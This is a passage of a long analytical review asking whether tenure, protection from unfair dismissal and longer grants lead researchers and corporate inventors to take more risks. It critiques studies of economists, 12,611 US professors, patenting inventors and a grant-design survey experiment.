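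That result is only weak evidence against the idea that tenured professors stop trying. As the critic concedes, well-known professors get more invitations to present their work and may draw bigger audiences, so they could collect more comments without working harder. The sample also seems to have been small, perhaps about a hundred observations. And if the acknowledgements come only from papers in leading journals, they leave out professors who had stopped writing papers good enough to appear there.

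The reply also cites a theory in which universities find it best for research effort to decline over a career. If that theory is right, the decline may not be a problem, but it would still be a decline in effort, which doesn't support the claim that tenured professors take more risks.

### Age, service duties and slow citations

Economists might publish less after tenure simply because they are older. To test this, Brogaard and colleagues grouped 1,331 professors by how long they took to get tenure. Output peaked in the tenure year for those tenured in their fifth year, and close to it for those tenured in their sixth or seventh. The groups who took longer were small and their results noisier, but the general pattern was similar.

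This is good evidence that the peak does not come at a fixed number of years into a career, but weaker evidence about the long decline that follows. To get larger groups, the researchers followed these professors for only five years after tenure. Everybody in the main sample also aged ten years after getting tenure, which could explain some of the decline. The split also cannot show that tenure caused the peak. A professor who publishes several good papers early may get tenure early, in which case the peak would move with the tenure date even if tenure changed nobody's behaviour.

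Tenured professors also sit on more committees, run departments and do more consulting. Brogaard and colleagues argue that people with less time for research would drop their weakest projects first, so a larger share of their papers should be home runs. They add that committee work wouldn't lead professors to write more papers that nobody cites.

The argument holds only if professors can tell which projects are weak and are free to drop them. A busy professor might instead keep the same projects and give each one less attention, which would make them all worse. Professors may also be unable to drop some projects, such as papers with doctoral students, because they are part of the job. Five years before tenure, the professors' papers in the 2016 draft had 0.05 more authors than the average paper of the same year, and five to ten years after tenure they had about 0.35 more. This hints at more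 papers with students, but the draft does not report who the extra co-authors were. It does acknowledge that research may decline because tenure brings other duties and opportunities, not because it makes people lazy.

A more serious worry for a study of risk is that original papers may take years to attract citations. Brogaard and colleagues repeated the analysis using only professors tenured by 1994, so that every paper had at least ten years to collect citations. Between the second and tenth years after tenure, papers again fell by 15 per cent and home runs by 35 per cent. That largely answers the worry about slow citations, but an ambitious project might still take more than ten years to finish.

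The researchers also tested whether professors tried new things in their work after tenure. They checked 16,280 papers for a new co-author, a journal new to the professor, or a new subject area. Comparing each professor's papers before and after tenure, they found that the likelihood of a new subject area rose by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0. The other two measures changed just as little.

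This is more relevant to exploration than citations are, but the measure of subject area is crude. It classifies papers by journal and puts 16 general-interest journals in a single category, so an economist who moved from wages to monetary policy and published on both in the *American Economic Review* would appear to have stayed in the same area.

The 2016 draft also compares tenure with promotion to full professor, which often brings a large pay rise but usually no extra job security, because most of those promoted already have tenure. Papers and home runs peaked two years before this promotion and then fell for the next 12 years, by nearly the same percentages as after tenure. Brogaard and colleagues take this as a sign that people work less hard once they have won a reward. It at least suggests that job security is not needed to explain such a decline. But the promotion often comes only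 a few years after tenure, so much of the decline may be the post-tenure decline measured from a different date.

### Selection on a peak

Regression to the mean would cause some decline after tenure even if nobody changed how they worked. Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, argues that such a decline follows promotions of every kind, including tenure. In the abstract of an earlier version, he argues that this statistical effect always occurs, whereas whether tenured professors slack off depends on how their employer pays them.

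Economics departments probably strengthen this effect by giving a lot of weight to a few papers. Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, studied economists hired by the top 35 American departments and found that papers in the five most prestigious journals strongly influenced who got tenure. Getting a paper into one of those journals takes luck as well as skill, and the papers that get in are likely to be well cited.

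Brogaard and colleagues accept that selection probably explains much of the fall in the first two years. They argue that it can't explain the later decline, because the papers that won someone tenure would have appeared by then. That is correct if luck is short-lived, as in Lazear's model, where luck in one period is independent of luck in the next. But an economist who happens on a fruitful idea may get papers out of it for years. If that advantage shrank by a fifth every year, 64 per cent of it would remain two years after tenure and 11 per cent after ten. Output would keep falling for the whole decade, even if effort and willingness to take risks stayed the same.

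The table compares what each explanation predicts with what the study found.

| Explanation | Home runs | Poorly cited papers | Fit with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| More risk that pays off within ten years | More | More | Poor |
| More risk that fails or pays off later | Fewer | More | Good |
| Less risk, with the same effort | Fewer | Fewer | Poor |
| Less effort on each paper | Fewer | More | Good |
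| Luck that fades after tenure | Fewer | Possibly more | Good if the luck fades slowly |

The study is therefore decent evidence against the view that tenure soon leads to more major successes in economics. The decline seems most likely to come from less effort and fading luck, because these explanations don't require hundreds of able people to have made bad bets for a decade. But citations alone can't rule out unsuccessful risk-taking, much as a university in Gross and Bergstrom's model can't tell a failed gamble from idleness.

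A better study would compare tenured economists with similar economists who never came up for tenure, such as those at central banks, to show how much of the decline would have happened anyway. It would also look more closely at what professors chose to work on. This could considerably change how we interpret the decline, since Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* (2025) reports that researchers across 15 disciplines produced less influential but more novel work after tenure.

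## Twelve thousand American professors before and after tenure

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Tripodi and colleagues followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines for five years on each side of tenure. Unlike the study of economists, theirs looks closely at what professors chose to work on as well as how often others cited them. It provides good evidence that tenure affects how much professors publish, but much weaker evidence that tenure makes them bolder. The novelty of their work rose gradually, with no clear jump at tenure, and scientists' work tends to become more novel with age anyway.

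### Who is in the sample

The researchers began with yearly staff lists from 2011 to 2020, covering 314,141 academics at American universities that award doctorates. The lists give job titles but not contracts, so the researchers counted a professor as getting tenure when their title changed from assistant to associate professor. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, acknowledges that not every university ties tenure to this promotion. The resulting errors in dating tenure would blur a sudden change at tenure but are unlikely to create one. The researchers also had personnel records showing who had tenure at two large universities, and the trend in output changed around tenure there too.

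The staff lists contained 48,724 such promotions. Most of the cuts came from keeping only people promoted between 2012 and 2015, which left five years to observe them afterwards and reduced the risk that Covid-19 would distort the results. Tripodi and colleagues also dropped people promoted less than four or more than 25 years after their doctorates, and anyone whose papers did not fit a single discipline. They left out the humanities, where people often get tenure for books, and particle physics, where publication records look very different from those in other fields.

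The publication requirement for inclusion in the sample is a little unclear. The main article suggests that everyone had to publish both before and after tenure, which would have excluded people who stopped publishing once they had it. According to the supplement, one paper at any time in the 11 years was enough. The researchers seem to have used this looser rule, since they report a few people who published nothing after tenure.

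The results on topics use a much stricter rule, requiring at least five papers before tenure and five after. Only 8,963 people, about 71 per cent of the sample, met it. The rule would exclude a mathematician who spent the five years after tenure on one very hard problem and published two papers, though defenders of tenure would say the system exists partly for people like that.

### Why laboratories keep publishing

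On average, professors on the tenure track published more each year until the year before promotion, then stayed close to that peak. The pattern was the same at higher-ranked and lower-ranked universities. Output fell after tenure in five of the fifteen disciplines (business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science) and held up in the other ten, which include biology, chemistry and physics. Physics World's summary of the study, that tenured scientists "slow down", is therefore true of only some disciplines.

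The two groups seem to differ in whether people work in laboratories. In the five disciplines where output fell, teams are smaller, more papers have a single author and fewer have a co-author who is new to research. Professors there are also less likely to win grants, except in mathematics, where many people hold individual grants. Tripodi and colleagues found the same two patterns when they repeated the comparison for 170 narrower subfields, sorted only by whether the typical paper had more than three authors.

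Tripodi told Physics World that teams and steady funding may help laboratory scientists keep up their output. Another possible explanation is that tenure removes less of the pressure on them. A tenured biologist still has to win grants, and reviewers will want to see recent papers, whereas a tenured mathematician can keep working without a grant.

Students and postdoctoral researchers also do much of the work in a laboratory, so its output is a poor guide to how hard the professor is working. When the researchers counted only papers on which the professor was the last author, professors in laboratory fields still kept up their output after tenure. But the head of a laboratory is usually listed last, so this check can't separate the professor's work from the team's.

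Very few people in any discipline stopped publishing altogether. In laboratory fields, most professors published more papers a year after tenure than before, and many of them more than doubled their rate. These increases are less impressive than they look, because the years before tenure include the slow start of a career. Someone who published 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 papers in the five years before tenure, and then 6 a year afterwards, would show a rise of 50 per cent without beating their best year. In the other five disciplines, most professors published less after tenure, which is more striking because the comparison includes their first, least productive years.

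The gap between professors who published a lot and those who published little also narrowed until the year before tenure, then widened again in every discipline. This might well be because they were trying to meet a similar standard by a similar date, and could work differently once they had met it. Some may also be tired. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Do academics publish less after getting tenured?*, the sociologist Jessica Calarco says the results show why so many researchers feel burnt out by the time they get tenure.

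The peak in output around tenure is fairly good evidence that the tenure decision itself matters. It appeared both among people promoted six years after their doctorates and among those promoted 14 years after, so it isn't simply an effect of age. An early run of good papers could bring tenure forward, as it could for the economists, but an eight-year difference probably reflects time spent in postdoctoral jobs more than the speed of promotion. The size of the peak is harder to interpret, because professors about to face a committee have a strong reason to finish papers that could otherwise have waited a year.

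### Fewer hits after tenure

Papers in the top 5 per cent by citations, or "hits", made up a larger share of professors' papers before tenure than after it, and the number of hits per year generally fell as well. Professors were also more likely than chance would predict to publish their most cited paper while on the tenure track. Tripodi and colleagues calculated the chance rate by shuffling each professor's papers a hundred times and recording where the most cited one landed.

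Earlier research had found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. The researchers found the same in random samples of other scientists and among people working for government agencies, but the tenured professors' most cited work came early. They see this as a sign that the threat of dismissal brings out people's best performance.

Selection could produce the same result without any change in performance. Suppose that 50 of 100 assistant professors write their best paper before the tenure decision and 50 write it after. A committee promotes all of the first group and half of the second. Of the 75 people with tenure, 50 did their best work before getting it, although the decision changed nobody's work. The government researchers faced no such test at a known point in their careers, so their best papers would still be spread evenly.

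How much this matters depends on how often universities deny tenure, and some rarely do. Physics Today's *When tenure fails* mentions that the physics department at one large public university denied tenure only twice in 25 years. But people who expect to be denied may leave before the committee meets, and they would be missing from the sample too.

Age probably explains part of the fall in the share of hits. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, studied 13,680 professors in Quebec and found that the average impact of a professor's papers declined steadily until the age of 50 to 55. But the number of highly cited papers each professor wrote kept rising until retirement, whereas the number of hits in the American study generally fell after tenure. Age is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in the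 number of hits. Good luck before the tenure decision that didn't continue afterward would explain it better, as it would for the economists.

The most recent papers in the American study came out around 2020, so they had at most five years to attract citations before the study was published. Comparing papers of the same age solves this problem only if all kinds of paper gain recognition at the same speed. If unusual papers take longer, and professors write more of them after tenure, some of the post-tenure papers not counted as hits may become hits later.

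### Adding a topic without leaving the old ones

In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic, meaning a cluster of papers with no counterpart before tenure. About a third dropped at least one topic, and nearly everyone kept at least one. Professors seem to add to their earlier work rather than replace it.

The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because Tripodi and colleagues do not say how often people without tenure started something new. Most researchers probably would in any five years of their careers, with or without a secure job. More professors added a topic than dropped one, which suggests that their interests broadened. But most laboratory scientists also published more papers in the second five years than in the first, so a new cluster had more chance to appear.

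Scientists generally change topics less as their careers progress. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, tracked the research topics of more than 566,000 scientists and found that the overlap between one year's topics and the next year's rose with experience and then levelled off. This is compatible with the American result, since a scientist can start a new project while spending more time on familiar ones. But it means that starting one new topic in five years is a weak sign of adventurousness.

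In laboratory fields, new topics accounted for the steady output. When the researchers counted only papers on topics that professors had already worked on before tenure, output fell after tenure in all 15 disciplines. They consider new topics an important part of how laboratory scientists keep publishing. The drop is weak evidence about tenure, though, because it would also appear if they had divided careers at any other date. Old topics run out eventually, and a topic that starts after the dividing date can't add to the total before it.

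The more revealing comparison covers the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic. Their pre-tenure papers on topics they later kept had the highest hit rate, followed by their papers on new topics and then their post-tenure papers on the old ones. The researchers suggest that these professors moved on because their earlier lines of work were yielding less and less.

The weakest results came from professors who kept to topics they knew. This is evidence against the idea that hits became rarer mainly because tenured professors took bold risks that failed, since papers on new topics should then have done worst. Some of the decline among professors who kept their topics is to be expected, because people tend to stay with topics that have gone well for them, and an exceptional run is hard to repeat.

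New topics also look better than they should, because the analysis misses attempts that produced no papers or only one. A single paper with no links to a professor's other papers belongs to no cluster, so it doesn't count as a new topic. The professors who did start new topics may also have explored just as widely before tenure, since *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) describes lasting differences between scientists in how widely they explore.

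Professors who have nearly exhausted a topic could also be expected to look for new ideas with or without a secure job. In Manso's model, a lower chance of success with the known method makes a new one relatively more attractive, whether or not the worker would lose their job for failing.

### A gradual rise in novelty

The results on novelty come closest to supporting the usual defence of tenure. The share of papers that drew on unusual combinations of sources rose after tenure. Professors' most novel paper also appeared after tenure more often than chance would predict, though Kellogg Insight's claim that they "almost always" published it then goes well beyond what the study reports. The rise in the share of novel papers remained when Tripodi and colleagues used another measure, which ranked each paper against others from the same subfield and year, so it does not just reflect a general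 change in what scientists cite.

Part of the rise came from papers on new topics, which were more novel than papers on old ones. Professors also began to cite more unusual combinations of sources when they stayed with their old subjects.

Professors' papers were slightly more likely to be novel after tenure, by 1.6 percentage points when comparing papers by the same person and allowing for subfield. The professors published about 32 papers each over the 11 years, or roughly 15 in five years, so the increase amounts to one extra novel paper for every four professors in the five years after tenure.

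When the researchers compared papers by the same person in the same journal, the increase was 0.7 points, or about one extra paper for every ten professors. More than half of the rise therefore coincided with a change in where people published. This comparison may be too strict, because a scientist who explores a new area often has to publish in new journals.

The timing of the rise is a bigger problem than its size. Tripodi and colleagues write that there is "no obvious sharp break at tenure" in novelty, whereas the growth in output stopped abruptly. A simple before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a jump at tenure from a gradual rise. The midpoints of the five years before tenure and the five years after are six years apart, so a steady rise in novelty of just under 0.3 percentage points a year would produce a 1.6-point gap even if tenure had no effect.

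A study of 12.5 million scientists gives good reason to expect a slow climb. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes the study, which Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published in *Science*. It covered scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. The longer they had been publishing, the more their papers tended to combine work that others had not connected. Wu's explanation, given to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, is that people know more as they get older, so they have more to combine.

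Some of those 12.5 million scientists had tenure, so job security may explain part of the apparent effect of age. But the study covers many countries and far more people than have ever held a tenure-track post in the United States. The simplest reading of the American results is that professors' work became more novel after tenure largely because they were older and had read more.

The same study makes it harder to treat novelty as a sign of daring. As scientists aged, their papers became less disruptive, meaning less likely to displace the older work they built on. The average age of their references also rose by about a month for every year of their careers. A senior professor can score well for novelty by combining two established ideas without threatening either. If the purpose of tenure is to let people challenge what their colleagues believe, disruptiveness would be the more relevant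 measure, despite its faults, but the tenure study does not include it.

None of this rules out an effect of tenure. The delay among the Howard Hughes investigators suggests that research takes time. If tenured professors also needed several years to turn new freedom into papers, novelty would not jump in the year of tenure. It would start rising faster a few years later, but the researchers do not report that it did.

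A better test would compare people at the same stage of their careers, some with tenure and some without. For example, it could take professors nine years after their doctorates and compare those who got tenure in year seven with those who would get it in year eleven. If security encourages novelty, the first group's work should be more novel. Tripodi and colleagues broke down their output results this way but did not report the same breakdown for novelty, although the sample seems large enough.

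Their article is careful to call the link between tenure and novelty a correlation. Tripodi went further when he told Physics World that the results show tenure "allows scientists to take more risks". The results are compatible with that claim, but they would look much the same if tenure had no effect on risk-taking.

### Four comparison groups

The researchers also compared the professors with people who worked under other arrangements.

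| Comparison group | Who they were | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Untenured peers | People who did not get tenure during the period | Same year and subfield of doctorate, with about 1,500 people on each side |
| Emigrants to Europe | Researchers with American doctorates working in Britain, Germany or France | Same year and field of doctorate |
| Government researchers | Researchers with American doctorates working for US agencies, including national laboratories | Same year and field of doctorate |
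| Staff ineligible for tenure | Employees of two large American universities | First 11 years in the job |

Average output changed smoothly in all four comparison groups, with no turn like the one the professors showed at tenure. This helps rule out some other explanations. If a change in academic publishing had caused the turn, or if scientists generally stopped increasing their output about ten years after their doctorates, the comparison groups should have shown it too.

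The method partly creates this contrast, however, because it lines up the American professors by their tenure dates. A researcher in Germany may also have worked frantically before getting a permanent job, but probably not in the same year as the American professor they were matched with. Averaging over hundreds of people with different deadlines would smooth out their individual peaks. The comparison shows that the turn follows American tenure dates, but not that American tenure affects people more than other countries' career hurdles do.

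The groups also differ in ways that matching on a doctorate can't fix. Some of the untenured peers may have missed tenure because their research was going badly, in which case low output caused their position rather than resulting from it. People who choose a national laboratory over a university may want a different kind of career. Tripodi and colleagues accept that people who enter the tenure track are a selected group and do not claim that these comparisons establish cause and effect.

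The main limitation on the question of risk is that the researchers compared the groups only on output, not on novelty or choice of topic. Benjamin Jones, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that the whole pattern, including the later shift to more exploratory work, appears distinctive compared with government laboratories and foreign universities. The comparisons support him on output, and the one with government researchers also supports him on the timing of people's most cited papers, but they don't show that the shift towards novelty was distinctive. Age would be the likely explanation if the government researchers' papers became more novel at the same rate, and the case for tenure would be much stronger if they did not.

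### The people who did not get tenure

The main sample includes only professors who were promoted, so it leaves out the people for whom the system worked worst. Not all of them were weak researchers. Physics Today describes Paytan, an oceanographer whom Stanford denied tenure in 2006, although she had won several early-career awards and her dean had placed her in the top fifth of the school's faculty.

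Leaving these people out makes it impossible to say how much risk professors take before tenure. The sample probably omits assistant professors who bet everything on a difficult idea and failed, but it includes those whose bet produced a hit, so risky research on the tenure track will look more successful than it was.

Selection by tenure committees could also distort the results on novelty. If the committees are as wary of very unusual work as the European Research Council's panels seem to be, they will promote some people whose recent work was unusually conventional for them. Those people's papers would tend to become more novel afterwards even if job security had no effect. Checking this would require records of the people the committees turned down.

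A change in the law can avoid part of the problem, because it alters the terms for everyone who enters a profession, not only for those who succeed. *The Effects of Tenure-Track Systems on Selection and Productivity in Economics* (2025) studies Italy's 2010 reform, which replaced open-ended posts for assistant professors with fixed-term contracts. The paper covers who stays in academia and how much they publish, but not how much risk they take. The reform also introduced minimum publication requirements for promotion, so a change in economists' behaviour could just as easily have come from those requirements as from the loss of security.

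## Corporate inventors and laws against unfair dismissal

Between 1980 and 1999, courts in several American states made it harder, at different times, for companies to dismiss their staff. *The Paradox of Inventors' Job Security* (Wehrheim, Melero and Palomeras, 2026) compared corporate inventors before and after these rulings. Those who gained protection produced patents that drew more on their employer's own technology, were less novel and were worth more to the employer. Defenders of tenure would predict the opposite. But corporate inventors have little of a professor's freedom to choose what to work on, so the study tests job security on its own.

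### What the courts changed

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. From the 1970s on, courts in most states made exceptions. *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2012) describes three. The public-policy exception bars a company from firing someone for refusing to break the law. The implied-contract exception applies when a company has led its staff to expect dismissal only for a good reason. The good-faith exception bars dismissals in bad faith even where the company had not led staff to expect this, and many legal scholars think it goes furthest. Thirteen states adopted the good-faith exception between 1970 and 1999, though two later reversed it.

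Losing a case could cost a company a lot. In California, employees won 68 per cent of wrongful-discharge trials between 1980 and 1986. The average award was $650,000, while these employees earned about $36,000 a year.

The rulings are useful to researchers because the judges were not trying to influence innovation. California's leading case, for example, concerned an airline employee. Acharya and colleagues found that a state's earlier patenting did not predict when its courts would adopt the good-faith exception, although richer states were more likely to adopt it. States also adopted the exception at different times, which helps to rule out national events as an explanation. In 1982 Congress created a new court for patent appeals, and patenting surged at about that time, but the court served every state.

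### Following the same inventor at the same company

Wehrheim and colleagues used patent records to link inventors to their employers. Their main analysis covers about 81,000 inventors at listed companies, and seven states that adopted the good-faith exception. For each of these states, they used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in its inventors' patents with the change in 36 other states, and then pooled the seven results. They compared each inventor only with their own record at the same company, so changes in the kind of inventor companies hired after the ruling could not produce the result.

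A patent lists earlier patents that relate to it. The researchers measured reliance on the employer's technology as the share of these references that went to the employer's own patents. A ruling raised that share by an estimated 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 3.6). If each patent has 20 references, that is about one extra reference to the employer's own patents for every two patents. The total number of references hardly changed.

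The online appendix to *The Paradox of Inventors' Job Security* gives a separate estimate for each state.

| State | Year of ruling | Change in share of references to employer's own patents (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1980 | +1.9 | 1.4 |
| California | 1980 | +3.2 | 2.0 |
| Oklahoma | 1985, reversed 1989 | +4.8 | 2.1 |
| Arizona | 1985 | −8.1 | 2.3 |
| Idaho | 1989 | +0.1 | 2.9 |
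| Delaware | 1992 | +0.7 | 1.0 |
| Louisiana | 1998 | +5.8 | 2.2 |
| All seven | | +2.2 | 0.7 |

Arizona's fall is larger than any other state's rise. The standard errors for single states are probably too small, because the method used to calculate them works badly when only one state has changed its law. Arizona's courts also adopted the public-policy exception in the same month, so it is hard to tell which ruling mattered. The effects are similarly hard to separate in Connecticut and Delaware, which each adopted two exceptions within six months. The average is still 1.9 points without Oklahoma and Louisiana, the two states with the clearest increases. The average is decent evidence that inventors relied more on their employers' technology overall, but a poor guide to what a similar law would do in any one place.

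The increase came mainly from financially strong companies. In the top quarter by dividends and share buybacks, cash flow, assets or sales, the share rose 5.8 to 13.3 points, depending on the measure. In the bottom quarter, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps protection from unfair dismissal means little to someone whose employer may run out of money. Large companies also tend to have more patents of their own to build on.

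Wehrheim and colleagues report that the patents also became less novel. In a summary of an earlier version, Melero, Palomeras and Wehrheim called them less disruptive, which is a different property. Neither term means the projects were less likely to fail, so the study is evidence about the kind of work inventors did, not a direct measure of how much risk they took.

### Why secure inventors might stay close to home

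The researchers' explanation starts from how long inventors expect to stay at their company. Some knowledge is useful only at one company, such as how its equipment behaves or why an earlier product failed, while other knowledge is useful to many employers. Suppose an engineer with ten years left to work can learn either something that adds 10 a year to her value, but only at her current company, or something that adds 6 a year anywhere. If she expects to stay for five years, the company-specific knowledge is worth 50 to her and the general knowledge is worth 60. If a new law leads her to expect to stay for eight years, the company-specific knowledge is worth 80, and she should learn that instead.

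Her inventions will then tend to extend what the company already has. They may be valuable to the company, but they will draw on a narrower range of ideas.

Wehrheim (2026), in *What kind of innovation do you want to create?*, imagines an engineer with less protection against dismissal, who knows she could lose her job if a single project fails. She picks problems that would interest other employers, so that she can take what she learns to a new job, and may come up with something more radical as a result. In Manso's model, by contrast, the threat of dismissal can push people towards the method they already know.

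Wehrheim and colleagues accept that job security also gives inventors a safety net, which could make them bolder. Their estimate combines both effects, so it suggests that the pull of the employer's technology was stronger, but the safety net may still have had some effect.

The higher private value counts against the idea that secure inventors simply stopped trying. But managers could have caused the shift instead of the inventors, and patent references cannot show who chose each project. A company that finds it harder to replace people has more reason to train them in its own technology and put them on projects that use it. Companies may also change what they want from research. *Shielding Firm Value* (Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi, 2019) found that when dismissing workers becomes more expensive, companies put more effort into inventions that cut production costs.

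Patents may also influence whether inventors stay with their employers, rather than only the reverse. Wehrheim, Melero and Palomeras found in earlier work, described by IESE Insight, that receiving a patent made early-career inventors 23 per cent less likely to change employers. If patents make leaving harder or less attractive, even a modest increase in job security could have a lasting effect on what inventors work on.

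### An earlier study that found more innovation

Acharya and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same kind of ruling. They followed 5,698 listed companies from 1971 to 1999. After a state adopted the good-faith exception, its companies' annual number of patents rose by 12.2 per cent compared with companies elsewhere, and citations to those patents rose by 18.8 per cent. The increases were almost the same per employee and per dollar of research spending. They became clear from the second year after the ruling and appeared only in industries that patent heavily.

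Their explanation is that once an invention succeeds, a company may threaten to fire the inventor so that it can keep more of the profit. Economists call this hold-up. Employees who expect it have less reason to work hard on an invention. In 2010 two video-game developers, Jason West and Vince Zampella, sued Activision, alleging that it had fired them weeks before it was due to pay them royalties on a hugely successful game. Activision countersued with accusations of its own.

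In the model, the company chooses the project and the employee chooses how much effort to put into it. Effort, e, is also the probability of success. A success is worth A and a failure is worth a. If the company replaces the employee, it gets only a fraction b of that value. A dismissed employee sues and wins with probability μ, and the court then awards them a fraction c of the value. The employee's best choice is

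e = [½(1 − b) + μc] × (A − a),

whereas the effort that would be best for both sides together is A − a. The expression in square brackets is the share of the value that the employee can bargain for. If the company could get 60 per cent of the value without the employee, and the law offers no protection, that share is 20 per cent. If the employee has an even chance of winning half the value in court, it rises to 45 per cent, and effort more than doubles.

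This differs from the usual argument for tenure. In Manso's model, the employer encourages exploration by tolerating early failure. In Acharya and colleagues' model, the law works mainly by protecting the employee's reward for success, and the employee never chooses between a safe project and a risky one. Their data show more patents and more citations, not more failures or more unusual ideas. In the version published in 2014, they claim that the laws encourage companies to invest in "risky but potentially mould-breaking projects", but they assume in their model that innovative projects are risky.

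### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Wehrheim and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Patents by the same inventor at the same company | Yearly totals for each company |
| Main outcomes | Use of the employer's technology, novelty, value to the employer | Number of patents and citations |
| Main result | More use of the employer's technology, less novelty, higher value | 12.2% more patents, 18.8% more citations |
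| Citations per patent | No clear change (about −4%) | Increase (about +6%) |

The main results are compatible. Suppose a company produces 100 patents a year, 20 of them novel. After the ruling it produces 112, and the novel share falls to 18 per cent. It still produces about 20 novel patents, and about 12 more ordinary ones than before. Wehrheim and colleagues could therefore be right that the typical patent became less novel, even if the company produced as many novel ones as before.

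The results on citations are harder to reconcile. Acharya and colleagues' two main figures imply that citations per patent rose by about 6 per cent. The inventor study estimates a fall of about 4 per cent, with a confidence interval from a fall of 10 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. The company totals include work by people hired after the ruling, who may have been better inventors, while the inventor study compares people only with themselves. The inventor study also gives more weight to companies with many patents. Either difference could explain the gap, but neither study tests this.

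Wehrheim suggests another way to reconcile his result with earlier research. Job protection may encourage ordinary employees to try out ideas because they feel safe if they fail, while professional inventors respond by specialising. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why his result differs from that of Acharya and colleagues, who also counted patents at listed companies. Many of those patents presumably came from professional inventors.

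*Holdup, Knowledge Transferability, and Productivity* (Ekinci and Wehrheim, 2024) presents a theory in which higher firing costs lead workers to put in more effort when their knowledge is useful enough to competitors. If job security also leads inventors to learn things that no competitor wants, its effect on effort could gradually weaken.

Other studies have found that these laws can reduce innovation. In *Labor Law and Innovation Revisited*, Francis, Kim and colleagues found that stronger job protection reduced companies' innovation in 20 rich countries outside the United States, partly, they think, because inventors worked less hard. *Penalizing the Underdogs?* reports a decline in innovation among companies that were already behind their competitors and most needed to replace outdated skills. The favourable American result may therefore not apply to other countries or to struggling companies.

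### Security without autonomy

The rulings gave inventors much weaker protection than tenure, because a company could still dismiss people if it could justify the decision in court. There was no probation, so the protection covered everyone in the job, not just people who had passed a demanding review. That makes the comparison fairer, because nobody picked the protected inventors for their promise. For the same reason, the result may not apply to people whom a tenure committee has selected partly because they work hard without pressure.

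The more important difference is control over the work. A tenured professor can usually drop a subject and start another without permission. An inventor may have some say over projects, but the company decides which ones to pay for and normally owns the patents. An inventor whose idea falls outside the company's business may have to leave to develop it. Acharya and colleagues mention Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where researchers developed technology that led to two separate companies, 3Com and Adobe.

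Wehrheim and colleagues studied only listed companies, so they may have missed novel work that moved to start-ups. Acharya and colleagues found that start-ups opened 12.4 per cent more business premises in states that adopted the good-faith exception, although they cite an earlier study that found fewer new firms. If inventors took their most unusual ideas to start-ups, their old employers' patents would look less novel even if the state as a whole had lost no novel work.

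Professors also have less reason to invest in knowledge that is useful to only one employer. They publish their results, get credit for them and can usually continue the same research at another university. This may partly explain why American professors' work gradually became more novel after tenure while the protected inventors' work became less novel, though age probably explains much of the professors' change.

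The inventors' case is good evidence that protection from dismissal does not reliably lead people to explore. When the employer sets the agenda and owns the results, staying longer can make its existing technology more attractive to work on. The study did not compare inventors who had more freedom with those who had less, so we can't conclude from it that adding autonomy would reverse the effect. Wehrheim advises companies that want breakthroughs to rotate people between jobs, work with outsiders, reward novelty and make clear that they won't punish failure, but he does not suggest letting inventors choose their own projects.

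## A survey experiment on longer and larger grants

The court rulings gave inventors safer jobs but no more say over what they worked on. Professors with unrestricted grants can choose their own projects, which makes it easier to test whether more time or more money leads to riskier research. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors to imagine a grant of random size and length and choose how it would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors slightly more inclined to take risks and untenured professors, if anything, less inclined. Changing a grant's size or length by as much as funders usually do had little effect on either group.

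Many funders expect more than this. HHMI has lengthened its terms from five years to seven and claims that the extra stability lets scientists take more risk. Tham and Myers (2023) quote this claim in a presentation also called *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, along with similar hopes from the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity.

Real grants offer few chances to test such claims. At the universities in the study, the median grant was worth $300,000 and lasted three years. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of grants ran for more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. A funder could create long, small grants for a trial, but an informative trial would be large and expensive. The study still seems to be a working paper, since the 2026 author page *Kyle Roy Myers* on RePEc, a database of economics research, lists only the 2023 version.

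### What the professors chose

Myers and Tham collected email addresses for 264,036 professors at about 150 American universities with large research budgets. They emailed half of these professors between October 2022 and March 2023, and 3.3 per cent completed the survey. Of the respondents who were professors and did some research, 59 per cent had tenure, 22 per cent were on the tenure track and 20 per cent held non-tenure-track posts. These respondents came from medicine, the natural and social sciences, engineering, mathematics and the humanities.

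The response rate of 3.3 per cent is very low, but the people who answered look fairly typical. Their universities received only 4 to 6 per cent less research money than those of everyone invited, and their own publications and grants were similar. Myers and Tham sent reminders and offered small incentives to people chosen at random, which raised the completion rate from 1.9 to 4.5 per cent. They found no clear sign from this variation that people who were harder to persuade to take part would have answered differently.

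Professors imagined unexpectedly receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million that lasted between two and ten years. They could spend it on any research project but could not extend the deadline. They then picked the "two most important changes this grant would enable you to make" from five options. The table shows how often they picked each option. It also shows how much doubling the grant's length or size would change that share, calculated from the study's coefficients.

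| Option | Share choosing it | Doubling the length | Doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to your current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

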